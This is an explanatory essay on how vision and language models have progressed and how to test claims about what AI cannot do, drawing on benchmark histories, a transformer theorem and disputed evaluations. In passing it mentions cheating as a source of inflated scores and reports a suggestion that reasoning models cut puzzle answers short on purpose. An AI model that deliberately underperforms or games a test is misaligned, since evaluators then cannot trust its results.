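# How rapid progress in vision and language models since 2020 bears on judging what AI cannot yet do

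## From narrow image classifiers to general-purpose models

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the 2010s did one job each. A program that labelled photographs, for example, could not translate a sentence. Since about 2020, researchers have built general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks by writing instructions or giving examples, without retraining the model for each task. The best of them write prose and software, answer questions about pictures and carry out long jobs on a computer.

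People now draw opposite lessons from this record. Some infer that AI will soon manage whatever it fails at today. Others point out that earlier systems also scored well on tests but did badly outside them. Both lessons affect how to treat a claim that AI systems cannot do a certain thing, and both have some support in the history of image recognition.

### Training and the ImageNet contest

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a list. At its core is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Pixel values go in and one score per label comes out. The program then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

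$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

Engineers set the parameters through training, not by hand. They start from random values, feed in a picture whose label they know, and compute a penalty, $-\ln p_{\text{correct}}$. If the picture shows a teapot and the program gives "teapot" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6; at a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1. The training software uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to lower the penalty, moves all of them a small step that way, and repeats the cycle over a very large number of pictures. Engineers trained the later systems in this history the same way, but with different data and different outputs.

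Researchers compare classifiers using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The most important one in the 2010s was ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the nouns of WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. Its yearly contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of those categories and provided about 1.2 million labelled pictures for training. Teams also received unlabelled test pictures and submitted their predictions to the organisers' server for scoring.

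The usual score was the top-5 error: the share of test pictures for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. (Each picture had one official label even if it showed several things, so counting only the first guess would have been harsh.) The winning entries improved like this, in the figures that *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) collects:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
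|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed image features | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The large improvement in 2012 came with a change of method. Earlier entrants wrote the procedures for detecting edges and textures by hand and trained only the last stage. AlexNet was a neural network (a formula built from many simple layers) that learned all its stages from the pixels. Russakovsky and colleagues report that by 2014 every leading team relied heavily on networks of the same family. The organisers changed some categories before 2012, so comparisons with earlier years are slightly inexact, but from 2012 to 2014 the data stayed the same and the error still fell by a factor of 2.4.

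A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on ImageNet classification. ResNet went below that in 2015, and people began to speak of superhuman vision. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017. By then the benchmark was saturated, meaning the best systems scored so near the ceiling that it no longer separated them.

### What the ImageNet score left out

The image classifiers of the 2010s did well on ImageNet but were weak in two other respects, the more obvious of which was breadth. A network trained for the contest could only return one of 1,000 labels. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of a system discussed below, an engineer who wanted any other output had to assemble a new labelled dataset, attach a new output stage and train the network again. Labels were also expensive. ImageNet had taken the work of more than 25,000 people.

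The other weakness appeared only when researchers tested classifiers on different kinds of photographs. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr and search engines, so its pictures tended to show objects in their usual places and the usual way up. A classifier can lower its penalty by relying on these patterns. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built a test that removed them. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to photograph household objects at home. For each picture, software randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object, so a worker might have to photograph a frying pan upright on a bed. Of the 95,824 pictures workers sent in, 50,000 passed checks.

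ObjectNet covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those 113, the researchers tested six leading classifiers published between 2012 and 2018, all trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45% lower than on ImageNet pictures of the same categories. These seem to be percentage points, since ResNet-152, a strong network of its day, got only 29% right on its first guess. The newer classifiers beat the older ones on both tests, but the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy did not shrink.

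The random design also let Barbu and colleagues look for the cause. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations of an object, and by about 15 points each for background and viewpoint. When they kept only the favourable conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its ordinary level. A little extra training helped less than it did on other datasets. Retraining the network's last layer on eight ObjectNet pictures per category gave 39% accuracy, and using 64 per category gave only 50%. Seven people were right about 95% of the time. That figure is preliminary and not exactly comparable to the 29% first-guess score, because the people only had to say which objects were present, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

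Researchers call this kind of change a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The objects in ObjectNet were ordinary, and most were in plain view near the middle of the frame. The ImageNet score measured how well a classifier named objects in photographs of a certain kind, though many people had taken it as a measure of how well the classifier could see.

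### GPT-3 and the prompt

Language models were the first to move beyond a fixed list of labels. Until 2020, the standard method was to train a network on a large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of a single task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote that fine-tuning usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. They also raised a concern similar to the one behind ObjectNet, that a fine-tuned model's score on a narrow benchmark may exaggerate how well it does the underlying task. Their alternative was GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2.

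GPT-3's training task was to predict the next word. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty for a text $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

This is the same penalty used for the image classifier, summed over the text, with the vocabulary replacing the list of labels. Unlike the images, the text doesn't need to be labeled by people, because the correct answer is the next word. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) reports that the training text came from web pages, Wikipedia and books, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts the amount used in training at 300 billion tokens.

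A next-word predictor can perform many tasks because a user can specify each one in the prompt, the text that the model continues. After the prompt "dog: chien, house: maison, bread:", the most likely next word is "pain", so the model translates "bread" into French even though no one trained it as a translator. The model's parameters stay the same, and only the prompt changes from task to task. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning and distinguished its forms by the number of worked examples in the prompt. Few-shot prompts contained as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100, one-shot prompts contained one, and zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction.

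Zero-shot, in the wider sense that researchers also use for images, means that the developers did not deliberately supply any training examples of the specific task. Training text from the web may still include such examples, since it contains quizzes, translations and sums. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a task from the prompt or recognised one from its training. They also found that a few of their test sets overlapped with the training text enough to inflate the scores, and they marked or withheld those results.

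GPT-3 answered 64.3% of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% few-shot, all without looking anything up. Its few-shot score equalled or beat those of the best fine-tuned models tested under the same restriction. On CoQA, which tests conversational question answering about a passage, it scored 81.5 out of 100 zero-shot, compared with 55 for GPT-2. It could also do three-digit arithmetic and unscramble words. It did poorly on some reading-comprehension sets and on ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another.

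The researchers had also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters. Performance rose fairly smoothly with size on most tasks, and larger models often benefited more from examples in the prompt. Anyone judging limits in 2019 had reason to think prompting was a poor way to do language tasks, because with GPT-2 it had given results far below fine-tuning (4% on one set of factual questions). But GPT-3 used much the same design as GPT-2 at about a hundred times the size.

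### CLIP and the open list of labels

In 2021 OpenAI did something similar for images. CLIP learned from pictures that already had text beside them on the internet, such as captions, so it too needed no paid labellers. Its training task was to pick out the snippet of text that belonged to a given picture from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. One network turned the picture into a list of numbers, another turned each snippet into a list of the same length, and training adjusted both networks until true pairs had similar lists and false pairs did not. To do much better than chance, the networks had to register whatever in the picture a caption might mention.

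Classification then needs no further training. To sort dogs from cats, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP computes which text fits the picture better. For $K$ candidate texts $t_1, \dots, t_K$ and a picture $x$,

$$p(t_k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(x, t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\,\text{sim}(x, t_j)/\tau}}$$

where sim is the similarity of the two lists and $\tau$ is a constant that training sets. It is the classifier formula from the start of this section, except that the labels are now sentences which anyone can write on the spot. The list of 1,000 has gone.

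OpenAI tested CLIP zero-shot on more than 30 datasets. On ImageNet, it matched the original ResNet-50, a network from 2015, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training pictures. Its score was below the best ImageNet results of 2021 but well above the 11.5% that an earlier zero-shot attempt using captions had reached in 2016.

The robustness result bears more directly on ObjectNet. OpenAI compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on test sets whose pictures differ from ImageNet's, and found that CLIP narrowed the gap by 75% in the best case. For example, if an ordinary classifier scored 76% on ImageNet and 36% on a different test set, a model with the same ImageNet score and a gap 75% smaller would score 66% on the other set.

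The reason the gap shrank is less certain. OpenAI conjectured that ordinary classifiers are like a student who has revised only from past exam papers. To test this, its researchers fitted a classifier to ImageNet's training labels, using CLIP's internal description of each picture as the input. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other datasets, chosen to measure robustness, did not rise. That is good evidence that fitting a model to a benchmark's own data can raise its score there without making it more accurate elsewhere. It does not show that this is the whole explanation, because CLIP had also seen far more varied pictures than any ImageNet classifier, and variety alone could make a model less dependent on seeing chairs upright.

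CLIP had clear weaknesses in 2021. It did barely better than chance at counting objects or judging how close the nearest car was. On handwritten digits, a beginner's exercise in machine learning, it got 88% right, while people get 99.75%. Its answers also depended on the labels it was given, so whoever wrote them took on part of the work and part of the risk. In one trial, the labels included offensive ones such as "criminal" and "animal", and CLIP assigned those to about 32% of pictures of people aged 20 or under. Adding the label "child" reduced the share to about 9%.

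### From 2021 to 2026

GPT-3 and CLIP both used the transformer, a network design in which each element of a sequence draws information from the others. It was made for text, but in 2020 researchers at Google showed that it also works on images if small squares cut from each image are treated like words. OpenAI found that this version, called the vision transformer, made CLIP's training about three times as efficient as a standard ResNet did.

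Using the same kind of network for text and images also let developers build systems that generate pictures from written descriptions, such as OpenAI's DALL·E (2021) and Stable Diffusion (2022). Most of the well-known image generators since 2022 start from random noise and remove it step by step, with the text guiding each step. Other developers attached an image network to a language model, so that one system could take a photograph together with a written question about it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was an early prominent example. How well such models interpret images has to be judged from separate evidence.

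Instruction tuning changed how people used language models. A raw next-word predictor that receives a question may well continue with more questions, because many web pages list questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and then on people's ratings of its answers. Unlike earlier fine-tuning for a single task, this training covers requests of all kinds. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought models trained this way to the public.

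By 2022, users had noticed that language models solve more mathematical problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. *Dive into Deep Learning* records that adding "Let's think step by step" was enough to get some of the benefit. Reasoning models, which followed in late 2024, are trained to produce long chains of such steps before they answer, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). They use more computation on hard questions than on easy ones. OpenAI released its first, o1, in preview that September and in full that December.

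An agent is a model run in a loop by surrounding software, called a harness, that gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command, for as many turns as the job takes. The model may be able to recover from an error because it can read the error message on the next turn. The same model can do much better or worse in a different harness, so an agent's failure always reflects the harness as well as the model.

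One way to check how general these models are is to see whether their scores on different tests rise together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Across eight benchmarks, ranging from school mathematics to common sense, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. As Krakauer acknowledges, later models are better at nearly everything, so the passage of time alone produces much of this correlation. Many models also have no score on many of the tests. Among the models from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived, the mean correlation on a smaller set of tests was only 0.43. That figure rests on four models, so it is at most a hint that skills have begun to vary more independently.

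The strongest systems of 2026 take text and images, reason at length before they answer, and work as agents. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the progress of language models using estimates by METR, a Berkeley research group that rates models by how long the programming tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could handle tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 managed 4 minutes, o1 40 minutes, and GPT-5, in August 2025, about 3 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours because METR had nearly run out of tasks that were too hard for the model. Those figures date from April 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

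## How to state a claimed limit so that it can be tested

### The argument from recent progress

People who expect today's failures to end soon usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Earlier AI systems failed at many tasks.
2. Informed people expected many of those failures to last.
3. Many of the failures ended within a few years.
4. Whatever ended them is still at work.
5. So a present failure is only weak evidence of a lasting one.

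AI fails today both at tasks it will manage in two years and at tasks it will never manage, so a failure alone is weak evidence of which kind a task is. It doesn't follow that any particular failure will end.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Premise 1 needs dated test results, with enough detail about the set-up to show that the failure wasn't caused by a faulty test.

Premise 2 matters because, if everyone had expected the failures to end, we could learn nothing from their ending about how far to trust pessimistic judgements now. The evidence has to come from statements that a fair sample of informed people made before the outcome, though it is much easier to collect the few that turned out worst. Surveys help a little. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers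 checked, notes that the median date by which experts expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. That suggests progress had surprised the experts, but it doesn't prove their earlier forecasts wrong. The report also finds that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts against which to check its methods.

Supporting premise 3 requires later results on the same tasks and a count of the tasks AI still could not do. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. This supports the premise only in part, because scores can also rise when test questions leak into the training data, and a list of saturated benchmarks leaves out everything AI still fails at.

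Premise 4 is about causes, so no number of past cases can establish it alone. One also has to find out what ended the earlier failures, whether developers can keep supplying more of it, and whether it would help with the failure in question.

A further difficulty affects premises 2 and 3 together. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus grants that later language models corrected many of the individual mistakes he had pointed out, but he still blames their remaining errors on the lack of a world model, an internal representation of how things change over time. Whether the limit he described has ended depends on whether it is defined by those mistakes or by their supposed cause. Unless both sides agree on a statement of the limit, each can claim that the same history supports its view.

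### Six items to fix

Making a claimed limit testable means rewriting it in specific terms before looking at the evidence. "AI cannot do bookkeeping" is too vague to test. A testable version, with invented figures, is: "On 31 December 2027, no model on public sale, given a small firm's bank statements, its accounting program and one attempt, will be able to close a month's books without a material error for at least 95 of 100 firms, at under $50 per firm." This version specifies the task, the system, the tools and number of attempts allowed, the success rate, the cost and the date.

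Depending on how a task is worded, forecasts of when AI will achieve it can differ by decades. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires that employers put the machines to use. Even with the definition held constant, framing the question differently moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

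The claim also needs to specify which system it covers, because "AI" may mean a free chatbot someone tried last week, the best current model, or anything engineers might one day build.

Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. The same model can fail or succeed depending on these, so anyone claiming a limit has to specify what is allowed. Otherwise, people who dislike a result can dispute it by crediting a success to the tools or blaming a failure on the prompt.

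A claimed limit needs to include a success rate because "can" has no fixed threshold. A program that finds a proof in 60 out of 100 attempts is useful to a mathematician who can check the proofs, but a payroll program that is right 60 times out of 100 is useless. The claim also needs to include a cost, because a result that takes a thousand attempts and a large computing bill may refute "AI cannot" without changing what anyone does at work.

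The date in a claimed limit shows which systems the existing evidence covers and when the claim expires. A claim that AI will "never" do something can't come true on any particular day, so the person who made it doesn't have to admit success or failure until someone else produces a counterexample.

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete, observable triggers for revising plans, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own. This trigger is far better than "human-level AI", but it leaves out the cost and the success rate, so one lucky project would meet it.

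### Four strengths of claim

"AI cannot do this" may also be any of four claims, which need very different support.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown yet | A careful search that finds no success | One documented success |
| Not possible for this model | Failure under many prompts, tools and budgets | A set-up in which this model succeeds |
| Not possible for this method | An argument or proof that covers every system built this way | Any system built this way that succeeds |
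| Not possible for any machine | A proof about all computers, or a law of physics | Any machine that succeeds |

"Succeeds" here means reaching the success rate that the claim specifies, at the cost it specifies. Most evidence is failed tests, which support "not shown yet" and, if the testers tried hard enough, "not possible for this model". People often then make one of the stronger claims without further evidence.

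Some claims about what no machine can do have proofs. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. But nobody has proved that machines can't drive a car or run a kitchen.

### LeCun's table

In 2022, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, made a well-known claim about what any model trained on text could learn. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he imagined putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Anyone can tell that the object will move with the table, but "there's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He concluded that a machine trained on text would not learn it, however powerful the machine was: "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is, it's never gonna learn about this."

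LeCun's claim is clearer than most because he specified that no model trained purely on text, whatever its size, would ever learn this. But he did not specify what would count as learning it. It might mean answering this one question correctly, answering reliably about all sorts of objects on all sorts of surfaces, or being able to steer a robot that pushes tables.

The claim failed by the easiest of these standards. In informal trials, later chatbots have said that the object moves with the table, and people now often cite the example as a failed prediction. The claim probably went wrong by assuming that if no text explains something, no model can learn it from text. Stories about trays, trains and earthquakes imply that things move with whatever they rest on, even if no writer says so.

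A correct answer to LeCun's exact question is now much weaker evidence than it was. Transcripts of the interview are on the web, so text explaining the example may well be in the training data. Many newer models also learn from images, so their successes are little evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

New variants make a better test. In 2024 Freethink published one in which a man puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down several times, and counts the vegetables still on top. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models at the time, chose one or two instead of none. So the correct answers to LeCun's question did not show a dependable grasp of objects and supports. But the puzzle has many distractions, such as whether a tomato is a vegetable, so a model might answer wrongly even if it can predict that things fall off an overturned plate. Developers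 have also long since replaced both models.

A testable version of the claim might be: "No model trained only on text and released before 2028 will correctly answer 95% of 500 newly written questions about objects whose supports are pushed, tipped or lifted, with any prompt but no tools, at under a dollar per question." This would be quite easy to check, except that the tester would need a strong model trained without images.

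LeCun's wider thesis never depended on the table example alone. In the same interview he argued that text holds only a tiny part of what one needs to know about the world, and that training machines to predict video could give them some physical common sense. He was still as firm in 2025, when he said in the podcast episode *EP20* that trying to reach superintelligence by scaling up language models is "just never going to work". His company, AMI, builds world models that predict what will happen in terms of an abstract description of a scene, without generating every pixel. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models do well where manipulating symbols is itself the reasoning, but will never manage everyday common sense and planning. He thinks a reliable agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions before it acts.

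The failure of the table example removes one argument for this thesis but does not refute it. It also gives some reason to distrust similar examples, because the reasoning behind this one seemed sound to an expert and was wrong. Agents that now complete programming jobs of several hours do plan, in some sense, but LeCun could answer that programming is symbol manipulation. The thesis would be much easier to judge if he named an everyday planning task in advance, with a success rate. He would also have to say what still counts as a language model, because if one that has trained on video and practised in simulated kitchens passes the test, he could fairly call it a world model and claim to have been right.

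### A theorem and its conditions

LeCun's claim about a method rested on an informal argument. Some limits on what transformers can do have been proved mathematically, and these look like the firmest kind.

A transformer processes its input in a fixed number of layers. It can handle all positions within a layer in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one before it. A longer input adds positions but no layers, which causes trouble with tasks that seem to need one step after another. Suppose there is a row of five differently coloured cups and a list of $n$ instructions for shuffling them. A person would find the final order by keeping track of the current order and updating it $n$ times. This is an example of simulating a finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states (here the 120 possible orders of the cups).

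Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately cannot solve all problems of this type. Nor can it always decide whether a network of one-way links contains a path between two points. They then asked what changes if the model may write intermediate steps and read them back before it answers. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ steps for an input of length $n$. They proved that

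$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left-hand set contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The right-hand set contains those it can solve with about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory. So each written step can do the work of one step of a computer, and the written text serves as memory. The results for different numbers of steps are as follows.

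| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Cannot simulate every finite-state machine |
| About $\log n$ | Little more; still cannot solve the path problem |
| About $n$ | Can simulate every finite-state machine |
| About $n^2$ | Can also solve the path problem |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Can solve exactly the problems that computers solve in polynomial time |

The cup problem is out of reach in the first row and solvable in the third, although the kind of network is the same and only the elicitation has changed. In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal could still cite tests in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed on problems of this kind. But the theorem was about models that answer at once, which reasoning models don't do, so a reader would have been wrong to take it as proof that the failure would last.

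The results also assume that the number of layers stays fixed while the input grows without limit, and that the model calculates with only about $\log n$ bits of precision. The impossibility results further assume that certain classes of problems are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results have their own conditions, including an idealised form of attention (the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions) and a small change to the standard design. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, list a newer result showing that a transformer with the kind of attention real models use can simulate any Turing machine if it is given unlimited written steps. If no such transformer could solve a problem, no ordinary computer could either. In practice, however, Merrill and Sabharwal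 call a polynomial number of steps with a large model "likely intractable".

Experiments show how much the conditions matter. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested small transformers on a task related to the cup problem, in which the model reads a list of rotations and must name an object's final orientation out of 60 possibilities. Transformers that wrote down each intermediate orientation were right every time, on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced those steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

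Without written steps, a network's depth determined how many rotations it could track. Two-layer networks tracked about the first 8, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. The theorem holds for all of them, since each one fails if the list is long enough. But someone whose lists never exceed 50 rotations could use an eight-layer network and ignore the theorem.

Whether a limit holds can also depend on the success rate required. A proof that no fixed-depth network solves a problem on every input does not rule out one that is right on almost every input. As He and colleagues point out, such networks can reach close to 100% accuracy on some of these problems without any written steps. On others, including their rotation task, no such network can do much better than guess when the lists are long. A user who needs 95% accuracy therefore has to know which kind of problem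 it is.

A theorem showing that transformers can do a task doesn't guarantee that a trained model will do it, either. He and colleagues put the rotation task in ordinary words to Qwen3-32B, an openly available reasoning model. When it wrote out its reasoning, it got 62% right on lists of 4 rotations and 29% on lists of 8. Without written reasoning, it got at most 3% right. Writing steps clearly helped, but the model often failed at something that transformers can do in principle. In another experiment, they chose a task that a network of fixed depth can fully solve without written steps. The small networks they trained to answer directly got only a quarter of the long lists right, because training had not produced the solution.

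## How to check that a test measures what it claims to

A test can mislead in two ways. It produces a false limit when a model fails for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, usually faulty questions, too small a budget or a poor harness. It produces a false gain when a model scores well without having the ability, which can happen through contamination (test questions or answers in the training data), shortcuts, tuning to the test, or cheating.

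Both errors can affect the same score. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair 500 faults in real software, and a repair counts if it passes the test code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems. In at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, the test code rejected correct repairs. That rate doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI picked ones that models often failed. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. So the score was too low on some problems and probably too high on others, and nobody can work out the net effect from the score alone.

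### Puzzles too long to write out, or impossible to solve

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported what looked like a hard limit on reasoning models. They tested models on four kinds of puzzle of adjustable difficulty and used a simulator to check every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of $n$ discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Another was River Crossing, in which $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

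The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then fell to almost zero. Near that point the models also began to write shorter reasoning, though most of their token budget was unused. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

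In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply drafted mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the test. The clearest fault was in River Crossing, where the models scored zero on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution.

Lawsen also objected that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a full list of moves needs this much room:

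| Discs | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could have written out the moves for 13 discs within 64,000 tokens. But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before 9 discs, where the answer would have fitted easily. He suggests that models cut their answers short on purpose, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models usually got it right. But there were few trials, and the program is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data.

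Strict marking might also explain some of the collapse, since one wrong move fails the whole attempt. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, it gets all $T$ tokens right with probability $p^T$. With $p = 0.999$ and the 2,550 tokens needed for 8 discs, that is 8%. A model that follows the right method but gets one token in a thousand wrong would therefore usually fail, and could appear to have no method.

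In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs, but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that with 8 discs, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. River Crossing accuracy had mostly collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling switched off, and its accuracy still collapsed. This makes bad luck in sampling an unlikely cause, though a model without random sampling can still make small mistakes that add up.

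Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, an outside group, then tested both objections on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each time from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 discs, even though no single answer was long. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

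So the River Crossing result was partly a false limit, though Gemini's success doesn't explain why the other models failed with three pairs. The Tower of Hanoi result mostly survived as a claim about several 2025 models, which lost track at around 8 discs when they had to list the moves without tools. That is a far weaker claim than that models face a fundamental barrier to reasoning. The researchers could have caught the worst faults in advance by checking that every puzzle had a solution and that the longest answer fit within the token budget.

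### Errors in the answer key

Checking an answer in research mathematics is much harder than checking whether a small puzzle has a solution. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of original problems written by expert mathematicians. The hardest problems can take a specialist several days. Other experts reviewed each problem. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again, and the second reviewers found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

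That estimate was far too low. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them. Of the 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. The earlier sample was random, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The second reviewers probably missed most of the errors or defined errors more narrowly.

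Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, had 50 problems, of which Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7. If the answer keys to all 19 were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. Leading models might then have levelled off near 62%, and people might have mistaken this for a limit of AI. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models score about the same but remain below the ceiling, and list faults in the benchmark among the possible causes of stagnation.

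A quick way to look for such faults is to start with the questions where several strong models give the same answer and the answer key gives a different one. Models trained on similar data can share a mistake, so a person still has to decide which answer is right.

### One model in two harnesses

Even a test with perfect questions can make a model seem unable to do something it can do, if the harness (the software that connects the model to the test) hinders it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two top scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

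The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. From one turn to the next, it carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI built for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns, and when the record grows too long, it condenses it. These are some of the results, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100:

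| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The table also shows why a tester should try more than one budget. A tester who stopped at medium effort in the Standard harness would have paid more and reported 38.6%.

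OpenAI had complained about the official harness that July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra now support it.

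Which score to use depends on the claim. The 99.9% is the one to use for the claim that "no AI system can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people", because one working set-up is enough to refute it for games of this kind. To measure progress from one model to the next, the harness has to stay the same. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which made the gain look like 92 points. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this.

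A harness can also add abilities that the test was meant to exclude. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third set-up that let it write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and planning programs for particular games. The people tested for the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

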